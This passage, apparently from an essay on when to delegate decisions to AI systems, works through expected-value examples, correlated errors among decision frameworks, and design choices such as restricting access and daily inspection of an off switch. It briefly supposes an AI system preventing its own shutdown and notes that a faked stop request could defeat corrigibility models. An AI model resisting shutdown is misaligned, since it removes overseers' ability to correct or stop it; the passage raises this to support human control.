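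A system may also be worth using because it can reach better opportunities. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three plus two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob averages 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he charged a fee of 1. Wider access can also make things much worse. If Bob could reach one more box and would wrongly open it, losing 10 on average, his overall average would fall to about −0.08, and Alice would do better alone.

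The calculation needs estimates of how biased the system is and which problems it will meet. When the stakes are low and the same decision comes up often, people can learn these by sometimes delegating and sometimes not. Herrmann and colleagues note that this becomes less feasible as the stakes rise. A company can learn within a month whether a system sorts customer complaints well, but it cannot use trial and error to learn whether the system would prevent its own shutdown once it had the power.

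### Decisions on which the surviving frameworks agree

Many decisions do not require a choice between frameworks. If every framework still under consideration recommends the same act, a decision-maker does not need to know which one is right, or to assign them the weights that hedging between decision theories requires. For example, a company can use an AI system to order spare parts without settling Newcomb's problem, provided its suppliers do not set their prices by running copies of the system.

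The agreement has to cover the case at hand, not just familiar cases that resemble it. Frameworks that agree may also share a mistake. Suppose three frameworks each give the right verdict 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in one case in a thousand. If half of each one's errors come from a single shared assumption, all three are wrong in about one case in twenty. Most of the models of corrigibility, for example, assume that a system knows who is asking it to stop, so a convincing fake request could make most of them wrong at once.

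Designers can sometimes avoid choosing between frameworks by changing the situation. The definitions of agency differ on whether a language model with frozen weights is an agent, but an engineer can deny the model access to the payroll system either way. The models of corrigibility differ on whether a system would spend resources to repair its own off switch, but the system never has to make that decision if technicians inspect and repair the switch every morning.
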